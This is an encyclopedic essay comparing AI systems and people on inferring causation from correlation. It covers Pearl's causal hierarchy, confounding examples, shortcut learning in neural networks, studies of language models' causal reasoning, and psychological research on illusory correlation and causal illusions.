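# Are AI systems more prone than people to inferring causation from correlation?

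## What it means to infer causation from correlation

To infer causation from correlation is to conclude that one thing causes another because the two vary together. The inference is sometimes right, and much of science depends on making it well, but it is wrong often enough that most statistics courses warn against it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems built with machine learning pick up patterns from large sets of examples, in which many things occur together without one causing the other. Some critics consider mistaking correlation for causation a particular weakness of these systems. Psychologists have documented the same mistake in people for decades.

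Two things correlate when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. One thing causes another when changing it from outside would change the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary survey in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. The survey is large and representative, and it gives the same result every year, but giving people bookshelves would not improve their gums. Richer and better-educated people buy more shelves and also see the dentist more often, which makes social position a confounder: a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The order of events does not establish causation either, because a cause has to come before its effect, but so do many things that are not causes. Concluding that one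 event caused another because it came first is known as post hoc reasoning.

### Ice cream and water rescues

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a standard example of confounding. Suppose a seaside town keeps records for 200 days, half hot and half cold. Ice-cream sales are high on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cold days. Lifeguards pull someone from the water on 40% of hot days and 10% of cold days, regardless of ice-cream sales.

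| | High-sales days | of which with a rescue | Low-sales days | of which with a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Cold | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The bottom row shows rescues on 34% of high-sales days and 16% of low-sales days. Psychologists measure such a relationship by its contingency, ΔP, which is the probability of the outcome when the possible cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* gives the formula as a/(a + b) − c/(c + d), where a and b are the numbers of days with the cause on which the outcome did and did not occur, and c and d are the same numbers for days without the cause. Here ΔP is 34/100 − 16/100, or 0.18. But it is 0 among hot days alone (0.40 − 0.40) and among cold days alone (0.10 − 0.10), so the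 0.18 comes entirely from mixing the two kinds of day.

ΔP therefore measures causal influence only if the other causes of the outcome stay the same whether or not the candidate cause is present, a condition that Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025) spell out in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*. (Even when ΔP is zero, people often report a causal link, which psychologists call a causal illusion.)

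Suppose the town council gives ice cream away, so that sales are high every day. This is an intervention, written do(sales = high), because someone sets the variable from outside instead of observing it. The giveaway doesn't change the weather, so there are still rescues on 40 of the 100 hot days and 10 of the 100 cold days, which makes 50 days in 200, or 25%. The rate is also 25% if the council bans ice cream instead.

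The two calculations differ only in their weights:

- Seeing high sales: 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.34
- Setting high sales: 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

High sales are a sign of heat, so 80% of the days on which an observer sees them are hot. When a decree sets sales high, they no longer indicate the temperature, and the share of hot days stays at one half. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the general rule in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), which is to take the probability of the outcome at each value of the confounder and average these probabilities, weighting each by how common that value is overall. The rule gives the right answer if temperature is the only common cause of sales and rescues. Pearl points out that in a case this simple, with three variables that may all be connected, no pattern in the data could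 support or refute that assumption.

Suppose the town had never recorded the temperature and had only the two figures, 34% and 16%. A different town, where ice cream really does give swimmers cramps and the weather plays no part, could produce the same figures. A ban there would cut the rescue rate from 25% to 16%, while in the original town it would change nothing. Statisticians call a causal effect identifiable when the available data and assumptions are enough to calculate it, and here they are not. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two states of the world generate the same data but differ in the quantity of interest, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both, however much data of that kind arrives. This holds whether a person or a machine does the estimating, so either one, given only the bottom row, should say that the effect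 can't be determined or ask about the weather.

Holding every recorded variable constant can create a correlation where none existed. This can happen when one of the variables is a collider, which is a variable with two causes. Once its value is known, evidence for one cause changes the probability of the other. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic. Ear infections and throat infections may be unrelated in the general population, yet a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection probably has a throat problem. The same effect has misled medical researchers. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) recounts that among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked have lower mortality. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do other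 conditions, some of them far more dangerous. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those conditions, which explains the difference in mortality without smoking protecting babies. An analyst needs some prior idea of what causes what to know not to adjust for birth weight.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and the ice-cream town supplies one for each.

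- **Association:** how likely is a rescue on a day when sales are high? The records give 34%.
- **Intervention:** how likely would a rescue be if the council made sales high? The answer is 25%, given the assumption about temperature.
- **Counterfactual:** last Tuesday was hot, sales were high and the lifeguards rescued a swimmer. Would they have had to if the kiosks had been shut?

On Pearl's account, answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one. Sales records therefore do not settle what a decree would do, and even a perfect experiment would not settle whether Tuesday's swimmer would have been fine without the ice cream. Suppose the council found a rescue on 40% of hot days with the kiosks open and on 40% with them shut. Ice cream could have no effect on anyone, or it could give a few swimmers cramps and keep as many others out of trouble by holding them in the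 queue. In the second case, Tuesday's swimmer might have been fine without it. Choosing between these explanations takes a model of how the effect comes about.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the upper two levels are not clearly distinct, because defining an intervention involves thinking about what would happen otherwise. Pearl replied that they differ strongly in a technical sense, and *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) questions the boundary on other grounds. The dispute matters little here, because the error at issue is answering a question about intervention, or about causes generally, with a figure that measures only association.

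### Predicting, acting and asserting

"Inferring causation from correlation" can refer to three different acts, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from treating them as the same.

A lifeguard without a thermometer might call in a colleague whenever the queue at the ice cream kiosk is long. This is predicting from a correlated cue, and it works because rescues are about twice as likely on those days. A council that shuts the kiosks to prevent accidents is treating the cue as a cause, and the closures won't prevent them. A newspaper that prints "ice cream causes drowning" is making a causal claim, which is false whether or not anybody acts on it.

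Using a correlation only to make a prediction is not a mistake. *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas have no effect on rain. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Many useful decisions are like the one about the umbrella, and for those a predictive cue is enough, even if it causes nothing.

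Using a prediction as advice can lead to bad decisions. Hernán and colleagues describe an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. A previous hospital stay may be one of its better predictors, but that does not mean refusing to admit patients would save lives. The mistake is harder to spot in other cases. Sosa and Betancourt warn that an AI system asked who should receive a treatment may list the patients at highest risk, who are not necessarily those the treatment would help most.

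The causal mistakes a system can make depend on what it can do. An image classifier, which assigns a label to a picture, can only predict. In one of Hernán and colleagues' examples, it maps a photograph of a retina to a diagnosis, but it doesn't compute whether surgery would change that diagnosis. If hospital staff use its output to decide what to change, they have drawn the causal conclusion themselves. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step. It can assert a false causal claim, such as that high sales cause rescues. A language model with tools to run programs, place orders or change settings is an agent, and can also act on such a claim.

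Pearl wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. Language models now do statistical work as agents, and *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests them on questions from all of Pearl's three levels, including some where the only correct answer is that the effect is not identifiable. The same system may therefore predict, recommend and explain in one conversation. Sosa and Betancourt see a particular danger in this because the system replies in much the same confident style whichever question the user asks.

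A model can make a false causal claim by disregarding the data, which is a different error from reading too much into a correlation. Du and colleagues gave language models invented health data about a drink, changing only its brand name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, regardless of what the data showed.

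### How a network comes to rely on a misleading cue

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It is trained on examples, such as photographs with the correct labels. The training program repeatedly runs a photograph through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure does not favour causes over other things that predict the label. Bell and Wang (2024) stress in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of examples perfectly. Developers have limited control over which of these functions they get.

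A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, shows what can happen when a network relies on a correlation. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location instead of shape.

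The link between place and shape was a spurious correlation, meaning that it held in the training data but did not reflect the relationship of interest, and so could fail elsewhere. The network's rule was a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and works only while that correlation holds. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given, exposed the shortcut. Photographs allow many such shortcuts. For example, networks have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass they stand on.

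The lifeguard's rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a price cut makes sales high on 80 of the 100 cold days, as they already were on 80 of the 100 hot days. Rescues then occur on 40 of the 160 high-sales days and on 10 of the 40 low-sales days, which is 25% in both cases. The queue at the kiosk no longer helps the lifeguard predict rescues, though the sea is as dangerous as before.

Relying on a cue that doesn't cause the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found very few that defined the term that way. Researchers more often meant that a cue was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not one a person would use, or did social harm. A non-causal correlation can still predict well. The height of the tides correlates with the brightness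 of the night because the moon drives both, so a model could predict tides quite well from moonlight. Reliance on a shortcut is evidence that a system's predictions are fragile, but testing those predictions can't show whether the system would also call the cue a cause or try to change the outcome by changing the cue.

### What "especially prone" would require

Showing that AI systems are more prone than people to inferring causation from correlation requires comparing the two on the same task. A high error rate in AI systems alone is not enough. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and found that 52 gave no human result. Only one of the other 49 stated how much time its human participants had. The audit concerns vision, not causal judgment, but a study of causal judgment without a human result could not support the claim that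 AI systems make this error more than people do.

In Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair comparison gives people and machines the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to tools. Tools matter a great deal for causal questions, since an agent that can split a table by temperature in a second has an advantage over a volunteer who watches 200 days of data go by on a screen. The choice of people also matters. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education; a panel of epidemiologists would set a much higher bar. A poor score may also come from the way the test presents the task rather than from a lack of ability. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) adopts this distinction between performance and competence from the psychologist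 Chaz Firestone.

The comparison must also look at the same kind of error in AI systems and people. A network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach has made a bad prediction, whereas a patient who credits a useless pill with a recovery has made a false causal claim. Counting both kinds of error together would not show whether AI systems or people are more inclined to mistake correlation for causation.

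## The view that machines are especially prone to the error

People who think machines are especially prone to this error argue mainly from how machines learn. Pearl made the best-known version of the argument in 2018. He described a learning machine as improving by adjusting its parameters over a stream of observations, much as natural selection slowly adjusts a species. He granted that this process can work superbly, as it did for the eyesight of eagles and snakes, but it took millions of years and never produced a telescope. People went from the naked eye to eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years. Pearl attributed this to people's mental model of their surroundings, which they can change in imagination to work out what would happen if they did something new.

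Pearl's central claim is that a machine without such a model, which optimises some property of observed data and refers to nothing outside the data, can answer only questions about association, the lowest of his three levels. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better objective will enable it to answer questions at the higher levels. Some defenders of deep learning had objected that it is more than curve-fitting because it guards against fitting the training data too closely. Pearl answered that the choice of what to optimise makes no difference.

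Strictly, this concerns what a machine can know, not how often it errs. A conclusion about how often it errs also needs the premise that a system with only associations will give an association as its answer when it has to answer a causal question.

### The same data from different causes

A small example shows why Pearl thinks more data cannot help. Let X and Y each equal 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and let them agree 80% of the time. A thousand observations would look like this:

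| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 400 | 100 |
| X = 0 | 100 | 400 |

Suppose X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X 80% of the time. Setting X to 1 then makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8. Now suppose instead that Y causes X. The coin sets Y, and X copies Y 80% of the time. The joint probabilities of X and Y are the same as before, but setting X to 1 does not affect Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

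A hidden common cause widens the range further. Forcing X to be 1 changes nothing in the 500 cases where X would have been 1 anyway, and Y is 1 in 400 of those. The table doesn't show what forcing X to be 1 would do in the other 500 cases. Y might be 1 in none of them or in all of them, so the probability that Y is 1 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. At the bottom of that range, setting X to 1 makes Y less likely than its usual 50%, despite the strong positive correlation.

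In each of these worlds, a network trained to predict Y from X will learn to output 0.8 when X is 1, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

### What the theorems rule out

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) set out the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and random noise. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates it as saying that, for almost all such models, observations do not fully determine the answers to questions about interventions and counterfactuals. "Almost all" has its mathematical meaning here, so exceptions may exist but are vanishingly rare. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that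 there are no exceptions between observation and intervention, since the observed probabilities never determine every interventional probability without added assumptions.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information can be missing. In the family of systems it constructs, a rule of fixed length answers questions about association, however many variables there are. The rule for interventions needs a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables, and even unlimited observations do not close this gap. The family is a worst case, so the result does not estimate the size of the gap in ordinary data.

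Assumptions can, however, supply what the data lack. In the ice-cream town, assuming that temperature was the only common cause made it possible to calculate the effect of a giveaway from the records. Some effects may also be identifiable even when others are not. The causal hierarchy theorem does not predict how a learner will respond to the missing information, and a system that replied "these data cannot settle it" would be consistent with the theorem and make no mistake.

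Observations carry some causal information, and Markov equivalence describes the limit. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independencies between variables, including those that hold only when other variables are held constant. One example is the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, where every effect copies its cause 80% of the time. In both, V₁ and V₃ are independent once V₂ is known, and they agree when both copies succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But if someone intervenes to set V₁ to 1, V₃ equals 1 with probability 0.68 in the chain and 0.5 in the fork.

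The collider V₁ → V₂ ← V₃ belongs to a different class, because knowing V₂ creates a correlation between V₁ and V₃ instead of removing one, and observations can reveal this pattern. The PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery, uses such patterns to find which variables are directly linked. It points the arrows at the colliders and leaves an arrow's direction open where the data don't determine it. This works only if there is no hidden common cause and no two influences happen to cancel out. So a machine that learns only from observations can recover part of a causal diagram, provided someone has built the right assumptions into it.

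### Causal parrots

Language models complicate Pearl's argument because they learn from text whose writers already had views about what causes what. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl said that ChatGPT had made him "reconsider my proof", which had not allowed for training data that contain causal information. He had asked it whether a prisoner shot by a firing squad of two riflemen would have lived if one of them had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him anyway, and Pearl graded the answer A+.

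Pearl still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own. He said it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was judging the systems of 2023 and offered no systematic test, but his broader position has changed little. He told the podcast Making Sense with Sam Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), that language models face mathematical limits that scaling up cannot overcome. For instance, he said, they summarise what doctors have written about a disease instead of discovering how it works from hospital data. In another interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he proposed testing them on raw data without access to articles on the internet, and said a language model would then be in "the same difficulty as you are".

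*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and fitting a causal model, with suitable assumptions about the noise, or by reading the claim in Wikipedia. A language model can predict the Wikipedia sentence as it does any other text, using only association, even though the sentence states a fact about intervention.

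In their worked example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because wealth drives both. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has independent one-in-two chances of eating a lot of chocolate and of having many laureates, while poor countries never do either. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates. If a decree made every country eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter of all countries would have many laureates, the same as without the decree. A model given text stating that wealth drives both, and that a quarter of countries have many laureates, can correctly give the share under the decree without analysing data from any country.

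Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the relevant fact was in the training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error, which is why they call the models "parrots". They acknowledge that they have not proved this. A proof would have to identify the causal facts in the training text, show that these are the best answers by the measure used in training, and show that models give them. They thought the first two steps were close to infeasible and tested only the third.

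The results fitted the conjecture at the time. Zečević and colleagues asked 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, Aleph Alpha's Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. The researchers suspected that its training data included the questions, which were already online, but they could not check.

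Another of their results is harder to explain as recitation. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about causal chains linking made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. The conjecture holds only if the general rule that causes link up in chains counts as a recited fact, but then almost any reasoning could count as recitation.

Even if the conjecture were true, it would not show that language models are especially prone to inferring causation from correlation. A model that merely parrots text would repeat the claims in that text and ignore the numbers it is given, as did the models that judged a drink by its brand name.

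### The kernel obstruction theorem

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) make the stronger claim that the usual ways of training and prompting a language model prevent it from reliably telling certain causal diagrams apart, regardless of the model or how much data it has seen.

In Roy and Parbhoo's task, a model receives a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, followed by a causal hypothesis. The correct answer is yes only if the hypothesis holds in every causal diagram compatible with the list. The model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. They call a model reliable if the right answer scores higher than the wrong one by at least a fixed margin, γ. Their proof has five steps.

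1. Represent each text, consisting of a question and a possible answer, by a vector of numbers called features. The score is a weighted sum of the features. The weight vector has length at most B, and each feature vector has length at most κ.
2. Assume that training changes the weights in this sum but not the features. This is roughly true when training moves a large network so little that its output responds almost linearly, a condition that theorists call lazy training. A function called the kernel then measures how similar two texts are, by comparing their features.
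3. Take one question with its right answer and the same question with its wrong answer. The two texts are nearly identical, so their similarity is at least 1 − δ for some small δ, where 1 means that the feature vectors point the same way.
4. If the two feature vectors are equally long, the distance between them is at most κ√(2δ).
5. Two weighted sums cannot differ by more than the length of the weight vector times the distance between the feature vectors (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The score margin is therefore at most Bκ√(2δ).

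If B and κ are both 1, the margin can be at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Keeping a margin of γ requires B to be at least γ/(κ√(2δ)), which grows without limit as δ approaches zero, and weights that large would violate the assumption of lazy training. Roy and Parbhoo add that δ shrinks as the number of variables grows, because the length of the list rises with the square of that number while the two answers differ in only a few words. Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly halves the largest possible margin. They apply the result to fine-tuning on labelled examples, to training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to learning from examples in the prompt.

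The algebra holds only under the condition in step 4, which Roy and Parbhoo leave out. For example, if one feature vector points the same way as the other but is half as long, δ is zero but the scores can still differ. A small margin also doesn't imply an error, because a model that always picks the higher-scoring answer is right whenever the margin is above zero.

A more serious problem is that none of the five steps concerns causes. They apply equally to asking whether a long contract mentions a deposit, the kind of question language models routinely answer. They also seem to apply to Roy and Parbhoo's proposed remedy, in which an unchanged language model answers small questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate diagram. This raised one model's score on a causal benchmark from 34 to 93 out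 of 100. But the small questions come with the same long list and also end in yes or no, so they should be just as hard if the argument from word overlap is right.

The theorem covers only lazy training, in which networks do not learn new features, and Roy and Parbhoo accept that leaving the lazy regime is a way to avoid its conclusion. It is unclear whether the theorem covers models that reason at length. The estimate of δ assumes that the reasoning behind right and wrong answers differs only at the final step, but pages of working that lead to different conclusions may have little in common. Developers also commonly train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers and is not among the methods the theorem covers. The test results are mixed. Two models with reasoning switched on scored only about a third of the marks without the separate program, but Roy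 and Parbhoo acknowledge that Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) got strong results from reasoning models by putting the PC algorithm in the prompt.

Roy and Parbhoo define a near miss as two diagrams that are not Markov equivalent but produce nearly the same statistics, yet they illustrate it with the chain and the fork, which are Markov equivalent. Both diagrams give the same list of correlations, so no human or machine could use it to tell them apart, whatever their training. The paper is also wrong that the two diagrams call for opposite answers. If the hypothesis is that V₁ causes V₃, the correct answer is no in both cases, because the hypothesis fails in at least one compatible diagram. A proper near miss would be a pair of 24-variable diagrams that differ at a single collider, and so in perhaps a few statements out of several hundred. The information needed to tell those diagrams apart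 would be present but hard to pick out.

One of Roy and Parbhoo's experiments does bear on overclaiming, though it did not test people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a small model by current standards, and tested it only on hypotheses that did not follow from the list. It rejected 70% of them when there were 7 to 10 variables but only 35% when there were 21 to 24, so on the largest problems it endorsed an unsupported causal claim about two times in three. The decline may only mean that the model learned to say yes more often to longer lists, since the share of hypotheses in the full data set that do follow rises from 16% at 7 variables to 46% at 18 and above.

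Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, agree that language models struggle with causal reasoning but attribute much of this to a shortage of examples with known answers. Nobody can observe, for instance, how a patient would have fared on a different drug. The researchers had language models write causal systems as computer programs, ran the programs to get correct answers, and trained models on the results. The models improved, even on medical material that was not in the training data. The questions supply the causal mechanism in full, so they test whether a model can calculate with known causes rather than infer causes from correlations. Still, the gains are evidence against a fixed barrier to causal reasoning in general.

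### Predictions to check against people

The limits on learning from observation apply to people too, and people also get many of their causal beliefs second-hand. Zečević and colleagues remark that most people recall that high places are colder, without looking at any measurements. If machines are *more* prone to the error, people must have something that machines lack. Pearl suggests that people have an inborn template for causal models, which experience fills in, and a habit of acting on things to see what happens. His example is a baby in a crib who tries every toy until it works out which ones make a noise.

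Researchers can test this view by giving people and a language model the same table, with invented labels so that neither can rely on remembered facts, and asking whether X causes Y. If machines are especially prone to the error, the model should assert a cause more often than people do when the table doesn't show whether there is one. If the model is only repeating claims from its training text, putting familiar labels on the same numbers should also change its answers more than it changes people's.

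Pearl told Mackenzie that a system trained by reinforcement learning finds out the effects of actions it has tried, but cannot work out from them what two actions would do together. If he is right, people should do better than such a system on combinations that neither they nor the system have tried.

A fair test would also separate people who can experiment from people who can only watch. If the first group did better than the model and the second did not, the model's disadvantage would come from being unable to experiment rather than from being a machine.

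Pearl himself gives a reason to doubt that people would do well. He told The Peterman Post that people need so strongly to feel in control of the world that they form false beliefs about causes, such as that a sacrifice will end a drought.

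## The view that people make the same error at least as often

Pearl's remark about sacrifices and droughts agrees with a long series of experiments. Since the 1960s, psychologists have shown people evidence in which two things were unconnected, and people have repeatedly reported a connection. The view that people make this error at least as often as machines rests on those experiments, although the psychologists were mostly writing only about people.

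Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models tasks based on those used in human studies. They concluded that the models overstated correlations in news headlines about as often as people do, or less often, but showed much more bias than people when rating treatments that did nothing. Their results therefore only partly support the view that people make the error at least as often. In a follow-up with the same main title, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had run no human experiment and that differences in method made the published human results an unfair baseline.

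### Words, drawings and inkblots

The psychologist Loren Chapman introduced the term "illusory correlation" in 1967 for the belief that two things go together when they do not, or more strongly than they do. In his experiment, described in *Frequency Judgments for Related and Unrelated Events* (Harris, 1981), people saw pairs of words, with boat, lion, bacon or blossoms on the left and tiger, eggs or notebook on the right. All 12 pairs appeared equally often, so bacon came with eggs a third of the time. When asked how often each pair had appeared, people overestimated the related ones, such as bacon and eggs, by about 10%. *Illusory correlations*, by DeVaughn and Ah Chuen, reports that they also overestimated pairs of unusually long words, which suggests that being noticeable can have the same effect as being related.

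Harris doubted that people overestimate related pairs in general. He proposed that people remember these pairs less exactly, so their estimates drift towards the average for the whole list. Rare related pairs would then seem more common than they were, and common ones rarer. Chapman could not have distinguished the two explanations, because all his pairs were equally common. Harris showed 85 students a list in which some pairs appeared two, four or eight times, and their judgments followed the true frequency less closely for related pairs. But in later experiments, when students had to recall one word from the other, the results resembled Chapman's, so the size of the illusion depends on how the experimenter tests for it.

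Chapman and his colleague Jean Chapman then studied clinical psychologists, and *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) summarises their work. In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws people and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's personality in the drawings. Among the clinicians the Chapmans surveyed, 91% took odd-looking eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82% took a large or emphasised head as a sign of intelligence, although many earlier studies had found no such links.

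The Chapmans next gave students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people. Every statement appeared once with every drawing, so no feature of the drawings could be correlated with any trait. The students still reported the links the clinicians believed in. In 1969 the Chapmans got the same result with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. This time the supposed links were with homosexuality, which American psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. The Chapmans' summary, *Test results are what you think they are* (1982), suggests that clinicians may project their preconceptions into what they write about a patient.

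Training did not protect people from seeing links that weren't there in a 1976 study by Dowling and Graham, which Watts and colleagues also describe. The study used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire scored on ten scales such as Depression. Dowling and Graham paired the scales with descriptions of behaviour so that no description went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw a link for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire saw one for nine. *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* (King and Koehler, 2000) extended the work to handwriting by pairing samples at random with invented personality profiles.

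Fear can have a similar effect. In a 1989 experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, women looked at pictures of snakes or spiders, mushrooms and flowers. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each kind of picture equally often. Women who were very afraid of snakes or spiders overestimated how often the shock had followed those pictures.

All of these participants were judging which things occurred together. Nobody asked them about causes, such as whether suspiciousness makes people draw odd eyes. The experiments show that people see correlations that aren't there, which is different from holding a false causal belief, though it can lead to one.

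### Rare behaviour and small groups

The students reading drawings could rely on what they already believed about eyes and suspicion. David Hamilton and Robert Gifford removed that possibility in 1976 by inventing two groups of people. Participants read statements about things that members of each group had done, some good and some bad. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, reproduce the numbers:

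| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive behaviours | 18 | 9 |
| Negative behaviours | 8 | 4 |
| Share negative | 31% | 31% |
| Share negative in participants' answers | 34% | 44% |

The groups behaved equally well, but participants remembered the smaller one as worse. In a second experiment, Hamilton and Gifford made positive behaviour rarer than negative behaviour, and participants then associated positive behaviour with the smaller group. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a dislike of minorities, though it could help to produce such dislike wherever bad behaviour is rarer than good. Hamilton and Gifford suggested that rare things attract attention, so when a member of a small group does something rare, people remember it better and think it happened more often.

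In 2004 Klaus Fiedler and Peter Freytag offered a rival explanation, which they called pseudocontingency. On this account, people notice that one group and one kind of behaviour are more common than the others, and they assume that the common group goes with the common behaviour and the rare group with the rare behaviour. They can do this without remembering which group did what.

The totals in the table show that this assumption is unsafe. Of the 39 statements, 26 are about the larger group and 27 are positive. The positive statements could therefore include all 13 about the smaller group and 14 about the larger group, or only one about the smaller group and all 26 about the larger group.

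Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) told participants only that one group was larger than the other, then showed them good and bad behaviours and had them guess which group each came from. Some participants never learned whether their guesses were right, but they still associated the more common kind of behaviour with the larger group. Hamilton and Gifford's explanation cannot account for this result, because these participants had never seen which group did what and so had no rare pairings to remember.

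Costello and Watts argue that the participants in such experiments are not making a mistake. Someone who has seen no bad behaviour from two members of a group has learned much less about the group than someone who has seen none from 20. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this. If every possible rate is equally likely beforehand, and a feature appears K times in a sample of N, the best estimate of its rate in the whole population is (K + 1)/(N + 2). The rule moves estimates towards one half, and moves them further when the sample is small.

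Applied to Hamilton and Gifford's data, the rule gives 9/28 (32%) for the larger group and 5/15 (33%) for the smaller one. It therefore justifies thinking the smaller group slightly worse, by about one percentage point. The participants' answers were ten points apart. Costello and Watts's model adds random noise in people's reasoning to the rule. In *Reinterpreting illusory correlation*, Berndsen and Spears defend the participants differently, arguing that they were trying to tell the two groups apart by building on real contrasts in what they had read.

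### Judging a useless pill

Helena Matute, Fernando Blanco and other psychologists use the contingency judgment task to ask people directly about causes. A participant plays a doctor testing a new medicine. Patients appear on a screen one at a time. The participant learns whether each patient took the medicine, often predicts whether they will recover, and then sees what happened. After 20 to 100 patients, the participant rates how well the medicine works, usually from 0 (not at all) to 100 (totally effective).

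The experimenters arrange the outcomes so that the medicine makes no difference. In an example from Carro and colleagues, 40 of 100 patients recover with the pill and 40 of 100 without it. ΔP is 0.40 − 0.40, or zero, so the correct rating is also zero. The first row below shows this example. The other two rows vary how common recovery and the pill are, but keep the total at 200 patients and ΔP at zero.

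| | Pill, recovered | Pill, not recovered | No pill, recovered | No pill, not recovered | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Recovery common | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Recovery and pill both common | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The pill is useless in every row, but the number of patients who take it and recover rises from 40 to 80 to 120. People's ratings tend to rise too. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, made both the cause and the outcome common because doing so reliably produces causal illusions.

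*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (Chow, Goldwater and colleagues, 2024) measured how the recovery rate affected people's ratings of an invented drug called Cloveritol. In one experiment, participants saw the totals on a single screen and rated the drug from −100 (makes the disease worse) to 100 (treats it effectively). The average rating was 7.3 when 20% of patients recovered and 19.4 when 80% did. Ratings were also higher when recovery was common in three experiments that showed the patients one by one.

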